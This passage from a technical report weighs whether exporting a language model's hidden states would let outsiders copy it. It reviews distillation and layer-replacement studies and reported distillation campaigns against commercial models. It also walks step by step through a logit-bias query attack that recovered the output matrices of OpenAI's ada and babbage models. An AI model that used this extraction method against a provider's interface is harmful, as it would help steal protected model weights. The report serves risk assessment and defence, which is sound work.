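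The method also needs little data. The team used a billion tokens, but a quarter of that gave nearly the same result (78.27% on MMLU, compared with 78.54%). The kind of text mattered more. Training on books from Project Gutenberg instead of a broad mixture of code, news and other text lowered the MMLU score from 78.39% to 74.84%.

The team chose one alternative for each layer and assembled them into a model that scored 78.39%, against 81.66% for the original. Training the whole assembled model on 45 billion tokens to imitate the original raised its score to 80.20%. Meta had trained the original on more than 15 trillion tokens.

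However, much of this success came from weights that an outsider wouldn't have. The smaller MLPs began with the most important neurons from the original MLPs, and the smaller attention layers began with averages of the original key and value matrices. The team trained each new attention step with the layer's original MLP in place, and each new MLP with the original attention step in place. The final design also left layers 16 to 42 at full capacity.

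One of the team's comparisons suggests how much the original weights contributed. The team made a model of similar speed by deleting attention steps and MLPs from the original without training any replacements. The remaining original parts scored 75.40% on their own, and trained replacements added only three percentage points.

Two other projects replaced the attention mechanism, which needs steeply more computation as the text gets longer. *Transformers to SSMs* (2024) introduces MOHAWK, a method that replaces attention with a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text. MOHAWK first trains the new component to mix information between tokens in the same proportions as the original's attention weights. It then trains each new block to reproduce the original block's output. Finally, as *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) explains, it copies the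 original's MLPs, normalisation and embeddings into the student and trains the whole student on the original's logits. An export of type (d) would supply the data for the second stage, but not the attention weights for the first or the parameters for the third.

In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) converted Qwen2.5 models to linear attention, a variant whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. They needed only 350 to 700 million tokens, and converting the 72-billion-parameter model cost less than $2,000. They describe the quality as close to the original's. They started from weights that Alibaba had already published, so the low price is weak evidence of what it would cost to build a model from hidden states.

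| Study | What it replaced | Original weights it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Dunefsky and colleagues | One MLP at a time | Everything else |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Every MLP | Attention, embeddings and output matrix |
| Bercovich and colleagues | Selected attention steps and MLPs | Everything else, and starting weights for the new parts |
| *Transformers to SSMs* | Attention | MLPs, normalisation and embeddings |
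| Goldstein and colleagues | Attention | A published model as the starting point |

### How errors build up across layers

A copied layer can be accurate by itself and still work badly when stacked with other copies. During training, it receives exact hidden states from the original model, but in the assembled model it receives the output of the copy below, which contains errors. It may change those errors as it passes them on, and it adds its own.

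A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows how much depends on the way layers treat incoming errors. Suppose that each copied layer adds an error equal to 1% of the hidden state's size, and multiplies the error it receives by a factor a. The error after layer k is then

eₖ = a × eₖ₋₁ + 1%

If all the errors point in the same direction, the totals after 80 layers are:

| Factor a | Error after 80 layers |
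|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 1.05 | 971% |

If a is 1 and the errors point in random directions, they partly cancel and the total is only about 9%. An outsider with 80 equally accurate layer copies could therefore end up with either a usable model or nonsense, depending on a and how the errors combine.

In real models, errors seem to grow from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to the hidden states of the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the effects. These had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. Bercovich and colleagues also tried assembling a model from the alternative with the most parameters for each layer, ignoring how well it worked in the model. The result scored 23.12% on MMLU, about the same as guessing.

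Training the assembled model as a whole addresses this problem because the later layers can adapt to the errors of the earlier ones. In NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter experiment, this training barely changed the MMLU score but raised the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, from 7.29 to 8.25, compared with 8.34 for the original model. The recipient of an export of type (d) could do this training without access to the running model, because they would have the text and the correct hidden state after every layer. If they had recovered the output matrix, they could also compute the original's logits.

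### From copied layers to a whole model

With an export of type (c), outsiders can train a useful approximation of one MLP, which the research requires. In Llama 3.1 70B, one MLP has about 1% of the parameters. The copy also reads and writes vectors in the closed model's coordinates, so it wouldn't work in a different model. Even with type (c) exports for all 80 layers, outsiders would lack the attention layers needed to connect the copies.

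An export of type (d) supplies training data for every layer, including attention. If it also includes the vectors that enter the first layer, the recipient can read off the embedding of every token in the text. The recipient would still have to train 80 layers from random starting weights, which none of these studies attempted. The methods for replacing attention kept the original model's other components in place around the new ones, and the NVIDIA team started from the original's weights.

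Bercovich and colleagues came closest with a comparison model that had the same architecture as Llama 3.1 70B but started with random weights. After training on 10 billion tokens, it scored 23.42% on MMLU, again no better than guessing. But the team apparently didn't first train its layers one by one on the original's hidden states, and 10 billion tokens is less than a thousandth of what Meta used to train the original. The result therefore doesn't rule out success with layer-by-layer training or a larger export.

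Researchers could test this on an open model. They would export the hidden states from every layer, train new layers in parallel without using the original weights, and measure the assembled model before and after training it as a whole. They would also have to train a second model on the same text and logits but without the hidden states, because only the difference between the two models would count as added risk.

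## Experiments that train a student model on hidden states

A competitor could train a complete student, usually smaller than the teacher, instead of copying the teacher layer by layer. Several research groups have trained students both with and without the teacher's hidden states. Their results depend heavily on the student's starting weights. Many of these experiments started from the teacher's own layers, which an outsider doesn't have, though an outsider can start from random weights or an open model.

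### Three ways to train a student

The simplest training signal is ordinary text. Suppose the text is "the river bank was steep". After reading "was", the student gives "muddy" a probability of 40%, "steep" 40% and "green" 20%. For "steep", the word that actually follows, the next-token loss (the measure used in the transcoder tests) is

−log(0.4) = 0.92

Training reduces the loss by making "steep" more likely and everything else less likely, even though "muddy" would have been a perfectly good continuation.

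A teacher's logits contain more information. If the teacher gives "muddy" 50%, "steep" 30% and "green" 20%, the student can learn from all three numbers. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which adds up p × log(p/q) over all tokens, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's:

0.5 × log(0.5/0.4) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.4) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.2) ≈ 0.025

Training now makes "muddy" more likely and "steep" less likely. Researchers often use a weighted sum of this loss and the next-token loss.

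Matching hidden states is less straightforward. The teacher's vector t might have 2,560 entries and the student's vector s only 640. Even if the widths were equal, the entries would mean different things in two separately trained models. Researchers therefore train a map R, often a single matrix, that converts the student's vector to the teacher's width. The loss is

‖t/‖t‖ − Rs/‖Rs‖‖²

The researchers divide each vector by its length, so only the directions have to match. They train R and the student together, then discard R. If R is a matrix, its output can vary in only 640 dimensions, so this student could not reproduce everything in the teacher's vector.

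Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026), in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, trace the idea of training a student on a teacher's hidden states to FitNets (2015), a method for image networks. FitNets first trained part of the student to predict the teacher's hidden states, then trained the whole student on the teacher's outputs. TinyBERT and MiniLM (both 2020) applied related methods to language models, also matching quantities from inside the attention layers. Such studies reported consistent gains, but mostly for encoders, which read a whole text at once instead of predicting how it continues. Guigon and colleagues know of only one earlier test on next-token predictors. It used a 120-million-parameter GPT-2 to train an 82-million-parameter student that started with some of the teacher's layers.

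### A test with equal computing budgets

Guigon and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the closest published test of what an outsider could do. They trained a teacher model with 3.4 billion parameters, 34 layers and a width of 2,560 on 106 billion tokens of C4, a large collection of English web text. The students had 123 million and 735 million parameters and started from random weights. The smaller one trained on up to 108 billion tokens and the larger on up to 168 billion.

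The researchers stored the hidden states of the teacher's middle layer and used them in two ways. In joint training, the student learned from text, logits and hidden states at the same time, with a small weight on the hidden-state loss. In two-phase training, which follows FitNets, the lower half of the student first learned to match the hidden states, using 1% to 5% of the computing budget. The whole student then trained on text and logits.

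All the methods had the same compute budget. For the smaller student, joint training uses 2.7% more compute per token than training on text alone. The first phase of two-phase training uses only 44% as much, because it runs half the student's layers and skips the output matrix. The budget doesn't include running the teacher, whose outputs were already stored. Someone who received an export wouldn't need to run the teacher either.

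The researchers tried 12 combinations of learning rate and other settings for each student. The table shows each method's best loss on held-out C4 text. Lower is better, and the teacher's loss was 2.397.

| Training signal | 123M student | 735M student |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 3.063 | 2.639 |
| Text and logits | 3.005 | 2.609 |
| Text, logits and hidden states together | 3.005 | 2.608 |
| Hidden states first, then text and logits | 3.000 | 2.607 |

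Training on logits lowered the loss by 0.058 for the smaller student and 0.030 for the larger. Two-phase training lowered it by a further 0.005 and 0.002, in each case less than 1% of the gap remaining between student and teacher. A 0.005 drop in loss would raise the probability of the correct token from a typical 40% to about 40.2%.

The gain was small but consistent. Of the 48 two-phase runs (24 per student), 44 had a lower loss on C4 than the logit run with the same settings, three tied to three decimal places, and one was worse by 0.001. Guigon and colleagues did not repeat runs with different random starts, so this consistency is their main evidence that the effect is real.

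The gain did not carry over reliably to other tests. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday common sense, the larger student's error rate was 42.8% with logits alone, 43.0% with joint training and 42.6% with two-phase training. Across six tests outside C4, the larger student did best with logits alone on three, two-phase training on two and joint training on one. The smaller student's results were just as mixed.

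### Why earlier studies found larger gains

Guigon and colleagues suggest several reasons for the disagreement with earlier work. Most earlier studies gave each method the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of computing, and some versions of hidden-state training use more computing per token. They also mostly used encoders, often after pre-training, when the student already has well-formed representations to align with the teacher's. Researchers who propose a new method may tune it more carefully than the method they compare it with. A technique designed for small image networks may also need substantial changes to work well in large transformers.

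Joint training uses only 2.7% more compute, so the extra compute can't explain much there. The paper's own runs better support the point about tuning. With a poorly chosen learning rate and other unfavourable settings, two-phase training lowered the smaller student's loss by 0.022, from 3.755 to 3.733. With the best settings, it lowered the loss by only 0.005. A study with a badly tuned logit baseline could therefore have overstated the benefit of hidden states several times over.

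Guigon and colleagues think the first phase may give the student a better starting point without changing what it can eventually learn. If so, hidden states would save some training but would not make the finished student much better.

The first phase did not need much data. For the smaller student, spending 1% of the computing budget on this phase gave almost the same best loss as spending 5% (3.002 compared with 3.000). That 1% covers about 2.4 billion tokens, or 12 terabytes of hidden states, which is about the size of the exports that interpretability researchers want. But the second phase used logits for about 100 billion tokens, which the recipient of a research export would probably not have.

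### What the test leaves open

The experiment used one middle layer, partly because of the cost of storage, whereas an export of type (d) would supply every layer. The students were also far smaller than the teacher, because the aim was compression. The results therefore provide little evidence about training a full-sized copy layer by layer from random weights, which nobody seems to have tried.

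The amount of training data may also affect how much hidden states help. The smaller student trained on 54 times as much text as the standard rule for compute-efficient training recommends, and the larger on 12 times as much. That much training could erase the advantage of a better start. An outsider with only a billion tokens might benefit more from hidden states, but Guigon and colleagues did not test training sets that small.

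Better methods might also extract more from the same vectors. *DistillLens* (2026) uses the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to a middle layer's hidden states to get provisional next-token probabilities. The student learns to match these as well as the final ones. Training with five middle layers gave a benchmark score of 21.12, compared with 17.56 for the same training without them. An outsider who had recovered the output matrix could compute the teacher's provisional probabilities from an export.

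*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) trains probes, which are small classifiers, on the teacher's hidden states, and then trains the student on the probes' predictions. This avoids the problem of matching widths. The method requires only hidden states and the correct answers for a task, so someone without logits could use it. But it produces a student for one classification task, not a general language model.

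### Students cut from the teacher

NVIDIA's Minitron project tested training on hidden states with a larger teacher, the 15.6-billion-parameter Nemotron-4. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) removed the model's least important parts and trained what remained to imitate the original.

Adding hidden states to logits in training made no clear difference to an 8-billion-parameter student that kept most of the teacher's layers. After 18.9 billion tokens, the student scored 58.3% on MMLU with logits alone and 58.0% with both. On HumanEval, a programming test, it scored 26.2% with logits alone and 26.8% with both.

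Hidden states helped slightly when the researchers removed half the layers. The student's loss was 2.155 with logits alone and 2.141 with the best combination of hidden states, but other choices made it worse, up to 2.240. The best results came from matching the student's third-to-last layer with the teacher's, which the researchers attribute to the final one or two layers being highly specialised. They recommend using hidden states only when a student has far fewer layers than its teacher.

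The copied weights mattered far more. After 1.8 billion tokens of training, students cut from the teacher had losses between 2.05 and 2.16, while a student of similar size that started from random weights had a loss of 3.95. Longer training would have narrowed this gap somewhat, but a separate experiment suggests that this would take a long time. A 4-billion-parameter model trained from random weights on 400 billion tokens scored 26.2% on MMLU, close to guessing. A student of the same size cut from the teacher scored 37.8% after training on the teacher's logits for 100 billion tokens.

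The copied weights were not enough by themselves. The 4-billion-parameter cut-down model scored only 24.6% when the team trained it on ordinary text, with the same computing budget as the version trained on logits. So the teacher's logits greatly helped a student that already had some of the teacher's weights, but the researchers did not test how much they would help a student with random weights.

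Later projects mostly dropped hidden states. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), NVIDIA's follow-up, used only logits, even for a student with half the layers of its 8-billion-parameter teacher. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which compressed a model for Polish, also used only logits. All these teams had full access to the teacher and could have used its hidden states with little extra effort. Their choice suggests that engineers expect little benefit from hidden states, at least when the student inherits weights.

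Yu and colleagues did find a clear benefit when they used their tool for recording internal states in a distillation experiment on HellaSwag. They fine-tuned the teacher, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, on half of the questions, and it scored 76.95% on the other half. They built students by copying 9, 18 or 24 of its layers and trained them on the same questions as the teacher.

| Student's training | 9 layers | 18 layers | 24 layers |
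|---|---|---|---|
| None after copying | 26.02% | 26.46% | 41.80% |
| Questions and answers, no teacher | 29.53% | 42.99% | 57.20% |
| Logits | 33.75% | 52.15% | 62.79% |
| Logits and hidden states | 36.18% | 55.14% | 64.75% |

Hidden states added 2.0 to 3.0 percentage points. This was smaller than the gain from logits over training without a teacher, but much larger than any gain in the Google DeepMind experiment.

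The copied layers probably explain part of the difference. These students had the teacher's width and already used its coordinates, so training on the hidden states adjusted weights in each layer that were already nearly right. A student with random weights has to learn the coordinates first. The training data were also limited to one kind of question, so a richer training signal could help more. The result is good evidence that hidden states can help compress a model one already owns, but weak evidence that they help an outsider build one.

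### Hidden states and mathematical reasoning

*OPRD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested training a student on a teacher's hidden states, using competition mathematics problems. In its method, On-Policy Representation Distillation, the student writes its own solution to a problem, the teacher processes that solution, and the student learns to match the teacher's hidden states on it. Ordinary on-policy distillation works the same way, except that the student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities.

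In the main test, the teacher and student each had 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers. The student learned from the teacher's hidden states at all 28 layers, over the last 2,000 tokens of each solution. The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on AIMO, a set of 83 problems from easier competitions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIMO |
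|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 32.9% | 21.9% | 62.2% |
| Trained on the probability of the sampled token | 42.3% | 33.5% | 77.0% |
| Trained on the probabilities of 16 tokens | 47.1% | 34.0% | 76.5% |
| Trained on hidden states | 49.8% | 34.6% | 79.1% |
| Teacher | 50.8% | 35.6% | 79.5% |

The student trained on hidden states scored 2.7, 0.6 and 2.1 points higher than the better of the two alternatives, and almost matched the teacher. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the smallest difference may not mean much. Training was also 1.44 times as fast, because the method doesn't calculate a score for each of about 151,000 tokens.

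Yang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, an estimate based on a single sampled token is noisy, whereas the hidden-state loss for a given solution has no such noise. Second, probabilities leave out information. Two final hidden states can differ substantially in directions that barely affect the probabilities, and the probabilities contain little information about how the middle layers produced them.

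The first explanation applies only to incomplete probabilities. Using probabilities for the whole vocabulary would remove the noise, but the researchers left this out of their main test because it requires so much memory. The second explanation is true of the middle layers, though the extra information may not be useful to a student. It applies less to the last layer, because anyone with the output matrix and precise enough logits could calculate that layer's hidden states. An advantage at the last layer would therefore come mainly from how the loss weights different errors.

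The larger obstacle for an outsider is that the teacher in this test was a version of the student further trained with reinforcement learning, so the two models still used nearly the same coordinates. Yang and colleagues warn that comparing the vectors directly would be meaningless for models with separate origins, even if they had the same architecture. An outsider would have this advantage only if the closed model descended from an open one. Because the student keeps writing new solutions, the method also needs live access to the teacher, which an export doesn't provide.

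A second experiment came closer to an outsider's situation. The teacher was Qwen3-4B, with 36 layers and a width of 2,560, and the student was the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with 28 layers and a width of 2,048. The researchers found the eight directions in which the teacher's hidden states varied most at each layer and trained a map from the student's hidden states to those directions. They froze the map and trained the student through it. After fitting, the two sets of vectors had a cosine similarity of 95% in eight dimensions, but only 77% in 2,048. By this measure, the two models shared only a small part of their structure.

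This time, training on hidden states worked less well than training on logits. It raised average accuracy across the three tests from 2.8% to 11.2%, while training on the sampled token's probability raised it to 15.3%. Training on hidden states first and then on probabilities raised it to 13.6%, less than training on probabilities alone.

Yang and colleagues put more emphasis on how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. By that measure, training on hidden states and training on sampled-token probabilities tied at 30.8%, and training on one and then the other gave 33.9%. These figures should be treated with caution because the paper gives the untrained student's AIMO score as 3.5% for the best of 16 attempts but 7.5% for the average, which is impossible. Training on hidden states had one clear advantage in that the student's solutions were shorter and less repetitive, averaging about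 5,300 tokens, compared with 16,000 for the student trained on sampled-token probabilities.

Training on hidden states also helped when the teacher and student divided text into different tokens. With Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning as the teacher, ordinary on-policy distillation failed completely, while hidden states raised the student's average accuracy from 2.8% to 5.0%, compared with the teacher's 50.0%. An outsider could also get around mismatched tokens by training on the teacher's written solutions, but the researchers did not compare that method with training on hidden states.

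### When logits add little to text

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Multimodal Emotion Language Models Larger Than 1B Parameters?*, found a teacher's hidden states useful for training a student that was not derived from the teacher. Both models describe the emotions of people in video clips. The teacher's language component was Qwen3-8B and the student's was Qwen3-0.6B. Of eight distillation methods, training the student to match the teacher's last-layer hidden states worked best overall.

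The teacher's top token had an average probability of 98%, and the next 19 tokens together had only 1.6%. A student can learn little more from logits this lopsided than from the chosen word alone. The hidden states still varied in complex ways, so they could provide a signal that the logits lacked. The same might be true of other tasks with short, predictable answers, but the experiment covers only emotion recognition.

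Their loss also differs from the usual token-by-token comparison of the student's and teacher's vectors. It projects both sets of vectors onto 200 random directions, sorts the values along each direction, and compares the sorted lists. The student therefore learns the overall distribution of the teacher's hidden states. In principle, shuffled vectors such as those in an export of type (a) could supply a weaker version of this signal, because the loss doesn't depend on matching individual tokens. Zheng and colleagues always compared vectors from the same answers, so they did not test this.

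### The cost of each signal

Hidden states take up much more space than the logits that engineers normally keep. Guigon and colleagues stored only the 128 largest logits for each token, whereas one layer's hidden state contains 2,560 numbers. Each logit also needs a label to identify its vocabulary entry. At 16 bits per number or label, the logits and their labels take up 512 bytes per token, and the hidden state takes up 5,120. For the 150 billion tokens of C4, that is about 77 terabytes for the logits or 768 terabytes for one layer's hidden states. Storing all 34 layers would take about 26 petabytes.

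It is not entirely clear whether 128 logits are enough. Guigon and colleagues cite a study that found the number of logits made little difference. Muralidharan and colleagues found that keeping 100 or fewer significantly reduced accuracy, and that keeping more than that worked no better than keeping them all. An interface that returns only a few probabilities per token may therefore give a student noticeably less to learn from than the full set would.

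If the interface returns only text, anyone who has recovered the output matrix can use it to compute the missing token probabilities from the final hidden states. This makes the final layer the most useful one for distillation in that case. The recipient can't do the same with hidden states from a middle layer, because they lack the layers that come after it.

### Added risk over logits and over text

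The table compares hidden states with logits in the main experiments. The first three rows show the effect of adding hidden states to logits, and the last two show the effect of using hidden states instead of logits.

| Study | Teacher and student | Student's starting weights | Effect of hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guigon and colleagues | 3.4B to 123M and 735M | Random | Loss lower by 0.005 and 0.002, other tests mixed |
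| Muralidharan and colleagues | 15.6B to about 8B | Cut from the teacher | MMLU 0.3 points lower |
| Yu and colleagues | 36 layers to 9, 18 and 24 | Copied teacher layers | HellaSwag 2 to 3 points higher |
| Yang and colleagues, main test | 1.5B to 1.5B | The model from which the teacher was trained | 0.6 to 2.7 points higher |
| Yang and colleagues, second test | 4B to 1.7B | Separately trained | Average 4.1 points lower |

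In the experiments that best match an outsider's position, adding hidden states to logits barely helped, and replacing logits with hidden states gave worse results. The clear gains came when the student shared weights or ancestry with the teacher. The emotion-recognition study is an exception, but its logits contained little information. Exporting one middle layer therefore seems to add little risk when an outsider already has good logits. There is much less evidence about exporting every layer.

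The added risk over text alone is probably larger, because final hidden states can supply logits. Logits clearly helped in all three studies that compared them with training without a teacher. But in those studies, the students without a teacher trained on ordinary web text or correct answers to test questions. A competitor with access to a commercial model would train on text the model had written, which is a stronger alternative. None of these studies compares hidden states with teacher-written text.

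Text that includes a model's reasoning can teach a student much more than final answers alone, which leaves less for hidden states to add. Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, trained cut-down versions of Qwen3-32B to sort financial headlines into 35 categories. Some students learned only the teacher's chosen category, and others also learned the reasoning it had written before choosing. Learning the reasoning restored some of the general knowledge that the students had lost when the researchers removed parts of the model, while learning only the categories did not, and in some cases made the loss worse.

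No published experiment comparing training on hidden states with training on logits or text appears to use a frontier model as the teacher. The largest teacher in the table has 15.6 billion parameters. Ghita and colleagues also used a 32-billion-parameter teacher, but only with logits and text. The tests of mathematical reasoning used teachers with no more than 4 billion parameters. Guigon and colleagues found a smaller gain for their larger student, but they compared only two students, trained on different amounts of text, which is not enough to show a trend.

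## What has been copied from commercial systems

No provider of a leading closed language model appears to have offered its hidden states in bulk, so nobody has had the chance to copy such a model from them. But outsiders have copied something from other kinds of output that commercial systems have returned. Researchers used logits to recover one layer from each of two OpenAI models. Outsiders have also used vectors sold for use in search engines to train fairly good imitations of the models that produced them. US companies and agencies say that several competitors have used text from commercial models to improve their own.

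### Logits: one layer of ada and babbage

At the start of 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial interface that returned complete logits. But OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let users add a number of their choice to the logits of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias that developers use to make a model favour or avoid certain words. Users could combine the two features to work out every logit.

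Suppose the most likely next token is "the", and an attacker wants the logit of "muddy", which is far down the list. The attacker adds 20 to the logit of "muddy", which lifts it into the top five, and the interface returns log-probabilities of −1 for "muddy" and −2 for "the". With the added 20, "muddy" leads by 1, so its original logit was 19 below that of "the". Each query can compare four tokens with "the". For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a complete logit vector therefore takes 25,000 queries, and recovering the output matrix takes slightly more than d such vectors. Finding only the width takes fewer queries, because the attacker needs the logits of just over d tokens for each prompt instead of the whole vocabulary.

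OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try this on five of its models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the output matrix | Typical error per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | Not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |
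| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. Carlini and colleagues recovered the full matrix only for ada and babbage, to protect the weights of the other three models. Judging by the tests on open models, random weights would have had errors roughly 30 to 40 times as large as those in the recovered matrices. As in those tests, the researchers measured the errors after choosing the best change of basis. They deleted the data afterwards.

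These are small, old models, and the attack recovered only the output matrix. The researchers wrote that they saw no obvious way to extend it beyond a single layer, because the rest of the model is nonlinear, but they invited others to look for one.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Partial fixes may not stop it. One version of the attack works even if the interface returns only the top token's log-probability and allows only two values of bias, though it is much less precise. Another version needs no log-probabilities. The attacker adjusts the biases until a different token ranks first, then uses the biases at which this happens to work out the differences between the logits. This took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the original attack. Carlini and colleagues suggested that providers replace logit bias with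 a list of banned tokens, but that can still reveal the ranking of the tokens.

By 2025, most major providers returned no log-probabilities, so an export of final hidden states would now give outsiders more new information than it would have in early 2024. If the export included logits, it would give recipients everything that OpenAI and Google removed from their interfaces.

### Vectors: copies of embedding models

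OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere also sell access to embedding models, which turn a whole passage of text into a single vector. The embedding table inside a language model, by contrast, has a vector for each token. A search engine computes a vector for each document and for the user's query, then returns the documents whose vectors point in directions most similar to the query's. These vectors are usually combinations of the network's last-layer hidden states, so they are the closest thing to hidden states that these companies sell.

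Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, tried to copy two of these models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. The first returns 3,072 numbers per text and the second 1,024. The researchers trained student models on up to 8.7 million web passages and search queries from the public dataset MS MARCO, each paired with the commercial model's vector for it. They estimated that the vectors cost $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere.

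At 16 bits per number, the OpenAI vectors would take up about 53 gigabytes. One layer's hidden states for a billion tokens, at a width of 8,192, would take up about 300 times as much, largely because there would be many more vectors. At OpenAI's price of $0.13 per million tokens, $88 pays for about 680 million tokens of text, but the interface returns only about one vector per 75 tokens.

The students were two versions of BERT, an open model that Google released in 2018, with 110 million and 340 million parameters. Each student averaged its last-layer hidden states, and a learned matrix converted the average to the teacher's width, much like the map R in the experiments on language models. Training rewarded the student for producing a vector that pointed in the same direction as the teacher's. Each run used a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory.

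The researchers tested the copies on BEIR, a set of search tests on subjects such as medicine and finance. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. A copy can encode both the queries and the documents, or only one of them while the original model encodes the other.

| Who encodes the text | Cohere | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Original model only | 52.8 | 52.5 |
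| Larger student only | 47.1 | 46.7 |
| Student for queries, original for documents | 51.9 | 47.4 |
| Original for queries, student for documents | 47.3 | 49.7 |

The last two rows test resemblance more strictly, because the student must put each vector where the original would have put it. For Cohere's queries, the student was almost interchangeable with the original. Tamber and colleagues suspected that Cohere's model was descended from BERT, since it has the same kind of tokenizer and the same 512-token limit. If they were right, shared ancestry may have helped, as it did in the experiments with language models.

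The copies were best on text like their training data. On two tests that use MS MARCO passages, the copy of Cohere's model scored 71.8 and the original 71.1. On FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, the copy scored 70.7 and the original 89.0. A copy trained on hidden states exported from ordinary web text would also do worse on other kinds of text.

A competitor who only wants good search results can get them without copying a commercial model's vectors, so a cheap copy doesn't prove that the vectors were essential. Tamber and colleagues cite an embedding model that other researchers built from the smaller version of BERT by ordinary training. It scored 55.1 on a similar set of search tests, where OpenAI reports 55.4 and Cohere 55.0. A copy is more useful to someone who needs to predict how the original will behave. For example, a spammer could use it to write passages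 that rank highly in a search engine that relies on the original.

Copying a generative model is much harder than copying an embedding model. An embedding model's whole product is the vector, so a student model that matches the vector has copied the product. A hidden state from the middle of a language model is an unfinished result, and even the final layer's hidden state determines only the probabilities of a single next token.

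Small errors also matter less in search. The system uses each vector once, so errors don't build up, and a slight error may only swap two documents that were about equally relevant. A generative model's output becomes part of its input, so one bad token can cause more errors in the rest of the answer. If a student had a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on each token, it would complete a 1,000-token solution without one about once in 23,000 attempts, though real models can sometimes recover from mistakes.

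The two tasks also require different amounts of knowledge. A model with 340 million parameters can identify whether a passage is about tax law or heart disease, and BERT could already do much of this before training on the commercial vectors. Answering a question about tax law, or writing working software, takes facts and skills that a model of that size can't store. The embedding results are good evidence that people can train a student cheaply from stored vectors, but not that the student would gain the abilities of a frontier language model.

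### Text: the distillation campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Reported copying of large generative models has relied on text. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
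| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning in multi-step tasks, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools in multi-step tasks |

DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Those grades could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model practises a task and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high grades. The student model would then learn from Claude's judgement of answers Claude did not write, rather than by imitating Claude's own answers.

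Anthropic has high confidence in its attributions, which rest on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It detected MiniMax's campaign before the campaign had ended. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. A recipient of stored hidden states could not switch to a new model in this way, because a fixed export covers only the version of the model that produced it.

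Anthropic gives no token count. If Claude wrote an average of 1,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be 16 billion, about a thousandth of the text Meta used to train Llama 3.1. That is far too little to train a strong language model from scratch, but it could substantially improve particular skills in a model that already has general knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the result depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power is available for training.

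OpenAI had made a similar complaint that month. It sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American developers, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). In April, the White House's science office issued a memorandum about industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China. The think tank CNAS (2026) quotes the memorandum in support of a stronger response.

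The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusations in a joint advisory in September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They write that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. They also claim that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model and that Z.AI collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5.

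Some details in the advisory don't fit together. The agencies write that DeepSeek drew on several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, months after R1 first appeared. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights anyone may download. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason for caution about which model contributed to which.

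On 30 September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI described a campaign targeting its models' protected reasoning, the working that a model writes before its answer and that OpenAI hides from users. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when the company stopped the campaign. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw that exposed the reasoning.

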